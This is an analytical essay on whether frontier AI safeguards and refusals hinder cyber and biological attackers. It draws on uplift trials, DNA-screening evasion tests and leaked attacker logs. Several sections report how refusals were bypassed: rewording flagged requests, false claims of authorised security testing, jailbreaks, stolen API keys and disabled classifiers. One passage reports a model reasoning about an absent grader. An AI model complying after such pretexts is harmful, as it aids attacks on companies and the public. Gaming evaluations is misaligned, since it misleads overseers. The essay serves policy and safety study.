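The main constraints on this stage are probably human and legal. Criminals rely on partners and hired services, and have to collect the money without being identified. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international police effort that disrupts such services. In November 2025, police took down Rhadamanthys, malware that steals information, and its customers had to look for alternatives and spend time rebuilding their methods. Many services come back, some within months, but police action probably still slows this stage much more than a frontier model's refusal does.

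### Which attackers still need a frontier model?

Uren's claim that everyday hacking no longer needs frontier models is well supported for weak targets. A man with little skill broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.5 by June. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Ransomware groups that will attack any victim can look for networks like these, so models' refusals to help with the hardest steps may hardly affect them.

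Epoch AI's experiment extends Uren's point to some people who keep their software up to date, because GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox versions as they came out. But the failure against Chrome shows that Uren's point doesn't yet apply to every widely used product. Attackers who need to break a particular hardened product, or move unnoticed through a particular well-defended network, can't choose an easier target.

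Government agencies and established criminal groups with skilled staff can build or buy an exploit, or guide an open-weight model through a long attack. A frontier model therefore mostly saves them time and labour.

Refusals matter most for people of middling skill, who in a cyberattack are those with a difficult target and the ability to organise an attack, but no expert to build the exploit or rescue a stalled operation. An unrestricted frontier model could replace that expert. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models can do so only some of the time, but the Firefox result suggests that a group with around $100,000 and competent engineers can already make up part of the difference.

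## Which steps toward a biological weapon depend on the strongest model?

No published test shows that any stage of making a biological weapon depends on the strongest model. If one does, it is most likely one that requires expert judgement, such as checking a plan for errors that would make it fail or working out why an experiment failed. There is much less evidence than for cyberattacks, because nobody can safely test a whole biological attack, and a trial of even a few laboratory tasks takes months.

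Public risk assessments broadly divide the work into planning, acquiring materials, laboratory work, production and delivery. The main difference from hacking, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* by the biosecurity group SecureBio, is that someone must obtain materials and do physical work to cause biological harm, whereas a model can find and attack a software flaw entirely on a computer. SecureBio, which tests AI models before release, therefore expects the danger to grow gradually, without a single threshold.

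| Stage | What mainly limits an attacker | What the strongest model may add |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information and judgement | Better plans, though still with fatal errors |
| Acquiring materials | Access to DNA and supplies | Possibly help in getting past checks on orders |
| Laboratory work | Hands-on skill, and good advice when something fails | Disputed |
| Production | Probably skill, equipment and organisation | Little public evidence |
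| Delivery | Probably skill, equipment and organisation | Little public evidence |

### Planning

Models help people with biology they can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts using the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

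Planning a whole project is harder than answering questions. For its safety report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons. The trials used a version of the model without its refusals. In the first trial, the biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

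The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these fatal errors, while the 10 with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and even the best attempt had two fatal errors. When Mythos Preview did the task alone with extra tools, it averaged 4.0.

The difference of 2.3 fatal errors between the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups is especially relevant here because Mythos Preview is restricted and Opus 4.6 is already on general sale, but it is weak evidence. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, one fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. If chance or small changes in conditions can make an older model look better by that much, a difference of 2.3 between groups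 this small is suggestive at most.

In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they saw no clear advance over earlier models. They also noticed that the model would add detail to a user's unworkable idea without flagging its problems.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test the model on every stage, from the first idea to dissemination. The median score was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert significant time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several said it helped most where they knew least, but one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. This matters more for novices, who may spend weeks following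 a bad suggestion that an expert can discard in a minute.

Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its trials don't show how much extra help someone with a 2026 open-weight model would get if Anthropic's models didn't refuse.

Despite the flawed plans, Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR's review of the company's Mythos 5.1 assessment points out that Anthropic's tests therefore focus on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, which is a higher threshold. MCNAIR calls for larger trials with people and more tests by outsiders. Anthropic's caution is consistent with its trial results, because a company can apply safeguards before anyone has proved that a novice could succeed.

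### Acquiring materials

Someone with a good plan still needs the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. In principle, a rejected order stops the project however good the AI's advice was, but only if the attacker cannot find a less careful supplier. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in DNA screening in the United States.

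AI may also weaken the screening itself. SecureBio tests whether models can get dangerous sequences past commercial screening software. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of OpenAI's newest model without biological safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on this test, slightly below the 72.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, Anthropic found in April that Mythos Preview did worse on an evasion test than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Skill at this step therefore doesn't reliably rise with a model's general ability, so the strongest model may not be the most useful to an attacker. The scores cover only the software, and a supplier that checks its customers could still reject the order.

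At this step, screening is a barrier outside AI, and frontier models would weaken it by helping people evade it. Refusing that one kind of request protects the barrier, but whether the protection lasts depends on how well open-weight models do on the same test.

SecureBio's assessment also showed that a model's own refusals can almost disappear from one version to the next. The group received GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations three weeks before its release in November 2026. With the full public safeguards, the model refused every request for help evading screening. SecureBio then tested the model's trained refusals alone, using a variant with the biology classifiers switched off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this condition, but the new variant refused only 2.1 per cent. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and carried on helping. This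 reduces the direct risk, but the user may still learn an approach that works on the dangerous sequence.

SecureBio told OpenAI about the missing refusals, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without classifiers. The classifiers would have screened ordinary users' requests anyway, but the missing refusals would have mattered if someone had jailbroken the classifiers or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer.

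A model can also refuse a request and still give part of the answer. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April with its filters off, the model sometimes declined to help with evading screening and then submitted a partly correct solution. It tended to discuss ideas freely but withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model helps novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from research directions and advice on which tools to use.

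Refusal rates also vary between frontier models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99 per cent of safe ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90 per cent of high-risk prompts. An attacker might therefore find a more permissive closed model instead of settling for an open-weight one.

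### Laboratory work

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants.

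The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each person was in.

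Access to models made no significant difference to the trial's main result, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). Biologists had expected about 27 per cent, and professional forecasters about 12 per cent. One of the trial's senior researchers writes that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat (METR, 2026).

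The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

Some of the other results favour the models. In the cell culture task, keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, a larger share of people with models reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to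 2.62.

A gain of that size could become important over a whole project. If a project needed five independent tasks and a model made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the project would be more than five times as likely to succeed. But that figure is only a possibility to test, because the range for a single task includes no effect, and people with models didn't complete the three core tasks together more often than people without them.

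### Why good answers may not produce good experiments

Most participants in the trial failed even though they could use OpenAI's o3. Before the trial began, o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR.

This is partly because experts write the questions in such tests, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or mention, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants who used the models more did no better in the cell culture task, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. By the end, participants with models had become less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them had become more convinced that AI would have helped.

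Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as handling equipment without contaminating a sample or seeing at a glance that cells look unhealthy. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos show the hand movements. Anthropic likewise warns, when discussing its planning trial, that a large gap would remain between writing a perfect procedure and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

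But wrong advice also explains a good deal. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which required only a computer, and then join them at the bench.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials and 12 finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, which made it look as if most people had failed for lack of hands-on skill. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded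 at the bench, 12 did, or 41 per cent.

On these figures, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had made a mistake that better advice could have prevented. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even among those 29, 17 didn't finish.

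Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. Their reanalysis doesn't show that avoiding these mistakes requires a frontier model. If an open-weight model can now choose the right DNA too, a frontier model's refusal to help with that choice makes very little difference.

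Models have continued to improve on written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images, and experts average 21.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent in April 2026, more than any expert SecureBio had tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 61 per cent in November. These scores may not translate directly into laboratory success, since models that already beat most experts on written tests produced little measurable gain in the Active Site trial.

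The trial may understate or overstate what happens outside it, and METR says nobody knows which yet. People may learn to use models better over time, and other companies may build tools that make the models more helpful. But Active Site's participants had a working laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials secretly, and never had to combine their separate results into one project. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have come out.

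### Production and delivery

Combining the steps may be the hardest part. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI overrate knowledge that can be written down. It says a weapons programme also has to connect its stages and keep people, equipment and organisation working together over time. Findings from Anthropic's specialists are compatible with this. Most could work with Mythos Preview towards a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps still took substantial expertise from outside the model.

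No public trial has measured how much a model helps with production or delivery, and researchers have good reasons not to publish one in detail. The lack of public trials is not evidence that these stages are easy or that AI cannot help with them.

Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the hands-on skill a user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. People still had to build it, prepare and replenish its supplies, and help when equipment failed. It also didn't work with living cells. An attacker without technical staff would need either to acquire such a laboratory or to get harmful work past the people who run one. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that laboratories customers can hire remotely mostly automate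 fixed procedures and cannot yet handle the range of work a human researcher does.

There is even less public evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic had two specialists in defence against chemical weapons test Mythos Preview, and their conclusions resembled those of the biologists. The company blocks high-priority requests that have no legitimate use and monitors for other chemical risks. As with biological weapons, an attacker has to obtain ingredients and carry out difficult steps that often fail. But chemical weapons don't require DNA orders, so the evidence about DNA screening doesn't apply to them.

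### How much open-weight models already provide

OpenAI was one of the first developers to test how dangerous other people could make an open-weight model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes the company's study of its own model, gpt-oss. The researchers trained the model further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, to try to make it as capable as possible in that field. They did the same for hacking.

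Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. It added at most slightly to the biological capability already available from open-weight models. In the later conference version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) concluded that releasing the model would add limited new harm.

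That was a sensible way to estimate marginal risk in 2025, but the models compared are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about today's open-weight models.

Scores for the newest open-weight models on tests of dangerous biology are hard to find, so this section uses tests of ordinary biology instead. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 75.6 per cent, compared with 79.3 for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and 71.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* places Kimi K3, released in July, close to Opus 4.6 on most of its tests of drug research and molecular data. Opus 4.6 came out in February, which suggests a lag of about five months.

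Both comparisons may overstate how capable the open-weight models are. LatchBio found that Kimi K3 constantly reasoned about how a "grader" would mark its work, even when there was no grader, and spent much of its effort guessing what the test's writer wanted. A model that does this could be less useful on a real problem with no answer key.

Still, the best open-weight models are probably at least as good at biology as the closed models in Active Site's trial. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.2 in overall ability, and GPT-5.2 came out months after the trial ended. The trial is now a better guide to the help anyone can get from a downloaded model than to the help frontier models refuse to give. Refusals today withhold whatever additional help the newest closed models could provide, which no laboratory trial has measured.

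### Is advice or something else in short supply?

People who value refusals of biological requests tend to think that expert advice is scarce and that models can now supply it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, sees lower barriers to information as the most immediate risk. It says models can help people troubleshoot and can stand in for tacit knowledge that experts took decades to acquire. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

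Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide laboratory skill by how long it takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
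| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that some of these skills are much harder to learn than others, and that people wrongly treat them all as one high barrier. Plenty of students and amateurs learn the first few, and only the last ones take years. If an attacker needs those last skills, a model that can diagnose strange failures is extremely valuable, and refusing to do so withholds the expertise that is hardest to find.

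But Jia and colleagues also believe that the simplest route to harm requires only basic skills. If they are right, the case for refusals is weaker in one respect, because an attacker could learn those skills from public material or an open-weight model. The Norwegian case is a strong example of a determined amateur doing hard practical work, but it raises the same difficulty. He did the work years before chatbots existed, so no model's refusal could have stopped him.

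The other view is that the scarce inputs are mainly outside AI. They are hands-on skill, screened materials and an organisation that can hold a project together. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* concludes that governments should focus on disrupting attackers' efforts to gain expertise and connect the stages of a project, rather than start by regulating new technology. On this view, a frontier model's refusal removes one source of advice from someone who would probably have failed for other reasons.

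In Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis, bad advice explains much of the failure at one task, so better models could make a noticeable difference there. But more than half of the people who chose correctly still failed to finish, so hands-on work remained a serious obstacle. On present evidence, both advice and practical skill seem to limit novices, and improving one would still leave them limited by the other.

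To test whether refusals matter, a trial could give one group an open-weight model without refusals and another an unrestricted frontier model. The difference in the groups' success would estimate how much help users lose because of refusals. Ideally, a third group could send typed questions to a human expert. If most of that group also failed, the main obstacle would be something other than a lack of written advice, and a stronger model that only writes advice would probably change little. If that group did far better than the groups with models, future models could help much more than current ones.

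By a standard calculation, such a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to reliably distinguish a success rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent, over five times as many as Active Site had. Easier tasks or longer trials would produce more successes, so fewer people would be needed. METR puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million and says that most costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple. It considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money.

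The trials shouldn't recruit only novices either. Gounder reports that all five cases of risky biology that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists. Cases that one company happened to detect aren't a fair sample of attackers, but they suggest that the people best able to use a model's advice may already have a laboratory and know how to work in it. METR thinks trials with teams of experts are feasible but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

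Measuring how hard it is to obtain materials requires a different kind of test, in which authorised researchers place controlled orders with many DNA suppliers and record how many are filled. If nearly all suppliers refused, even excellent advice would help an attacker much less, but laboratory skill and advice would matter more if many orders were filled.

Even a large effect in the laboratory might change the overall danger by less than it seems. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The increase in likelihood would be smaller than the uplift if many would-be attackers fail at other stages or never try. Doubling the likelihood of an outbreak would still be very serious.

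A trial may come too late to inform a model's release. METR proposes running one about every six months and accepts that companies will release closed models between trials, because they can tighten the safeguards later if a trial finds a problem. It says this reasoning fails for irreversible releases, which include publishing a model's weights.

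## Do safeguards change which models attackers use?

Refusals have driven at least one known attacker from a closed model to an uncensored one. But most attackers whom researchers had caught using AI by summer 2026 were still using closed models. Refusals rarely delayed them for long, and several worked through stolen accounts. Nobody knows how many others run open-weight models in private, because outsiders seldom find traces of such use.

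### What each option costs an attacker

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids a closed model's refusals, logs and bans, but has to find suitable hardware and use a model that is some months behind the frontier.

A middle option is to use an open-weight model that a company hosts. Attackers then need no hardware of their own to run the model, and it is often cheap. Axios reports that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. But the host can keep logs and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can.

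| Obstacle | Closed model | Open-weight model on a company's service | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trained refusals and the developer's filters | Trained refusals and any filters the host adds | None, once the user removes them |
| Logs | On the developer's servers | Possibly on the host's servers | Only on the attacker's machines |
| Bans | Yes | Possible | None |
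| Cost | Charged by use, or free with a stolen account | Charged by use, often at a lower price | Hardware to buy, rent or steal |
| Ability | The best available | Some months behind | Some months behind |

### Saxe's argument about logging

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that logging did more than refusals to keep attackers away from closed models. He wrote this in June 2026, about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. He reasons that an attacker could keep opening fake accounts and could often talk a closed model into helping, but the developer still had a record of every request. If anyone discovered the operation later, that record would expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets.

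Saxe thinks this risk had helped limit attackers' use of AI agents since November 2025, when Opus 4.5 made long, largely unsupervised work practical. He calls GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model widely accepted as capable of such work. He writes that it can run privately on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Compressed versions would need less hardware.

If he is right, a closed model can deter a careful attacker even when it refuses nothing. Logging also spares the developer from deciding on the spot whether a request is criminal, which is the hardest problem with refusals. The record will still be there if evidence of a crime turns up later.

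The argument is weakest in its account of the past. Attackers seemed to make little use of AI agents, and Saxe infers from this that logging deterred them, but offers no measurement. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint gave Axios a different explanation that same month. He thought criminals didn't yet have the skill to use AI on as large a scale as they wanted, and that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had seen wasn't very good.

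If attackers were holding back because they feared their activity would be logged, many should have moved quickly to GLM-5.2, which they can run privately. If they lacked skill, a private model would change much less, especially since running one also takes some skill. A reader commenting on Saxe's post was surprised that criminals hadn't already adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, and suggested that large models are hard to deploy and that outside hosts may monitor their customers.

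Saxe expects an underground market to solve that problem, with criminals hosting open-weight models for other criminals. Customers would have to trust the operator, who could read everything they typed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation the company disrupted, in which a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. An attacker who leaves a closed model to avoid its logs may therefore end up exposed to a less scrupulous operator.

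### How open-weight models refuse as released

An open-weight model's built-in refusals matter mainly to people who use a hosted copy or don't know how to remove them from their own. Some criminals seem to be among them. According to Baker, within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. People who had removed the refusals would not have needed jailbreaks.

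CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in July. The model refused most of a set of 30 cyber requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and its answers with the jailbreak tended to contain less relevant detail. CAISI also gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, each allowing up to 300 turns, and it never refused.

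Together, the two results suggest that the model's refusals respond mainly to openly malicious wording. An attacker who doesn't mention a criminal purpose can get help building an exploit. The refusals therefore protect against attackers who state a criminal purpose, but probably against few others.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI tested the American models with their public filters and GLM-5.2 as downloaded, with no added filters. The comparison reflects the choice an attacker has, but it doesn't isolate differences in the models' training. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts and did not remove the model's refusals.

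GLM-5.3 appears to have weaker safeguards than Claude models, at least for hacking. In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular and Epoch AI, which don't sell rival models, met no refusals from GLM-5.3 in their own hacking tests.

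Claude's perfect record applies only to the attacks that Fasano and colleagues tried. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report ways to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so it evidently thinks some may exist. Criminals also got much more help from earlier Claude models than these tests would suggest.

### A hacker with stolen copies of Claude

The best-documented case became public in June 2026, in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. A friend of the researchers found that an intruder was using their server to attack other people, and copied the intruder's working files before cleaning up the machine. The files included two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with logs of more than 1,000 sessions. OALABS could read the hacker's prompts, the models' reasoning and every policy violation the models had flagged.

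The logs record break-ins at 14 or more companies. The hacker had little skill and often typed only a few vague words. Claude then looked for exposed services, wrote attack code and collected data. He presented all of it as authorised security testing. Opus 4.5 flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one, so at most about 1 per cent of the sessions produced a flag. After a flag, he reworded the request and usually got what he wanted.

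Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the models flagged the attacker's requests mainly late in the process, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, because a genuine security tester would be unlikely to want that. He eventually got a list of suggestions anyway, though nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. The models had already helped with the technical work, and an attacker probably needs their help least when trying to make money from the data.

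The researchers had more trouble than one would expect from this success rate. When they used Claude to build a program for analysing the hacker's logs, several of their own requests were flagged as policy violations. They argue against stricter refusals for this reason. In their view, an authorised test often differs from a ransomware attack only in that a client is paying for it.

The hacker clearly preferred closed models, but this may have had little to do with their quality. His Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, and he obtained it when the developer's whole server was copied in February 2026. His files also contained other stolen Claude installations, so he seems to have done this routinely. The closed model was free for him, already set up and in someone else's name.

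He also had little reason to switch to Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi 2.5, released in late January, because he hardly ever met refusals and Kimi would have given him worse help. Uren cites an independent evaluation that found Kimi competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

Uren believes that the same hacker could now easily do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer. OALABS makes a similar claim about Kimi. Neither tested this, and both may overestimate the hacker, who relied on the model he used for most of the knowledge. He often couldn't have recognised a weaker model's mistakes, which an expert could correct.

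No open-weight model that AISI tested had matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's long simulated attack until GLM-5.2 arrived in June. If Claude had firmly refused the attacker in February, he might have failed against some of the 14 companies. By the time OALABS published its findings, the same refusals would probably have hindered him much less.

The case doesn't fit Saxe's theory very well, since the hacker evidently wasn't worried about leaving a record. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name. But Saxe's argument is about attackers who think ahead, and this hacker plainly didn't.

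### What other attackers chose

A larger collection of logs shows a similar pattern. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a security study from Cisco Talos, examines prompt histories that attackers accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), these attackers mostly used closed models, and some appeared to be using compromised company accounts. Claiming to have permission was often enough to overcome a refusal.

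One attacker, who wrote in Spanish, did change models because of a refusal. The attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and spent a lot of time trying to get past the first model's refusals before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The refusals only delayed the attacker, whose resulting agent copied at least one application's database, with records of more than 1,300 users.

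Refusals caused more trouble for an attacker who was building a tool to knock websites offline. The model supplied the basic program and began to refuse only when the purpose became obvious. By then the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. But the attacker understood little about programming and needed the model's help whenever something broke, so they had to get past its refusals again each time. Cisco Talos considers this a real drawback for such users.

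By contrast, a skilled group that had built its own automated attack system met almost no resistance. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that refusals hinder unskilled people more, because they have to keep asking questions. They may also be less able to set up a good open-weight model instead. If so, refusals could be stopping some minor criminals who never appear in a study of attacks, while doing little to stop the attackers who cause the most damage.

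Anthropic's report covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its more capable Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic says these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

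Strong safeguards may well have pushed attackers towards the older models, but there are other possible reasons. Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months, and only selected users could get Mythos. Some attackers may also have been content with a less capable model, such as Haiku, Anthropic's smallest. The company can report only the misuse it noticed.

At least one group wanted something better than the public models. This Russian-speaking criminal group stole AI companies' access keys and used them for further attacks. It targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group may have wanted the model for its own attacks or to sell access to it, but either way it thought a model that nobody could download was valuable.

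Stolen access keys also weaken the protection that an account system provides. Anthropic says that criminals can sell the keys, use them for free computing, and hide their identity, because the activity appears to come from the key's real owner. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

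A stolen key lets an attacker use a closed model without paying and makes bans less effective, but it doesn't switch off refusals or logging. The developer can still see the attacker's methods and targets, even if the account is in someone else's name. Stolen keys therefore only partly affect Saxe's theory, because they help attackers who mainly fear arrest but not those who mainly fear that someone will learn what they are doing.

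The hardest case for Saxe to explain is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a state-linked hacking group. Such a group has good reason to keep its work secret and could presumably afford eight H200s, yet the operators used Claude to help build malware, run phishing campaigns and sort stolen data. Anthropic identified more than 20 of their targets and published details of their tools.

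This shows that the exposure Saxe describes is a real risk, but it didn't deter this group. The operators may have thought Claude's better performance was worth the risk, or they may have expected not to be caught. Other groups that read Anthropic's report could choose a private model instead.

### The attackers nobody sees

All of this evidence overrepresents closed models. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse of Claude, but Z.ai has no comparable records of how people use GLM-5.3 after downloading it. Cisco Talos collected logs that applications such as Claude Code and Codex leave on a user's computer, so its sample mostly contains people who use those tools. Running an open-weight model can also leave logs on the attacker's computer, but no company has a copy of them.

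An example with invented figures shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 80 in 100 attackers use open-weight models privately and 20 use closed ones. If investigators discover one in five of the closed-model users but only one in 50 of the open-weight users, about 70 per cent of the known cases will involve closed models. Most known cases could therefore involve closed models even if most attackers had already switched to open-weight ones.

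Careful attackers, whom Saxe expects to avoid closed models, are also less likely to make the mistakes that exposed these logs. The known cases are therefore better evidence about careless attackers than about careful ones. Anthropic's cases are further biased because the company chose the most notable and novel operations, which it says aren't typical.

The same problem limits what one can conclude from the lack of known attacks with open-weight models. Lambert wrote in Interconnects on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. This is some evidence against a sudden wave of very damaging attacks, which victims would have noticed whichever model was used. It is much weaker evidence about whether attackers were using GLM-5.3, or how much it contributed to the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn,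 because investigators who find malicious code on a victim's machine usually can't tell which model wrote it.

Developers of closed models could provide a partial test by publishing how much misuse they detected each month before and after GLM-5.2 came out. A sharp fall in June or July, especially among skilled attackers, would support Saxe's view that they had been waiting for privacy. A fall could also mean that attackers had become better at hiding, so the figures would be more convincing alongside evidence from computers that police seize. Those computers would show which models their owners had been running, including those that no company could monitor.

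## What did the months of delay buy?

The delay gave large software makers nearly five months to find and fix flaws before attackers could download a similarly capable model. It probably prevented some attacks, but nobody can say how many. Organisations that updated their software slowly, or had no access to the best models, gained much less.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. At the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had nearly equalled Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's trials. The months between are the closest thing to a natural experiment on keeping a dangerous capability from attackers, but they are an imperfect test of refusals because hardly anyone could use the model for the first two months. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public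 release. Refusals and filters became part of the protection only in June, when Fable 5 went on sale.

### Postponing harm and preventing it

If criminals get a capability five months late and nothing else changes, they do the same damage five months later. People are better off during those five months, but a delay prevents harm permanently only if someone uses the time to remove weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

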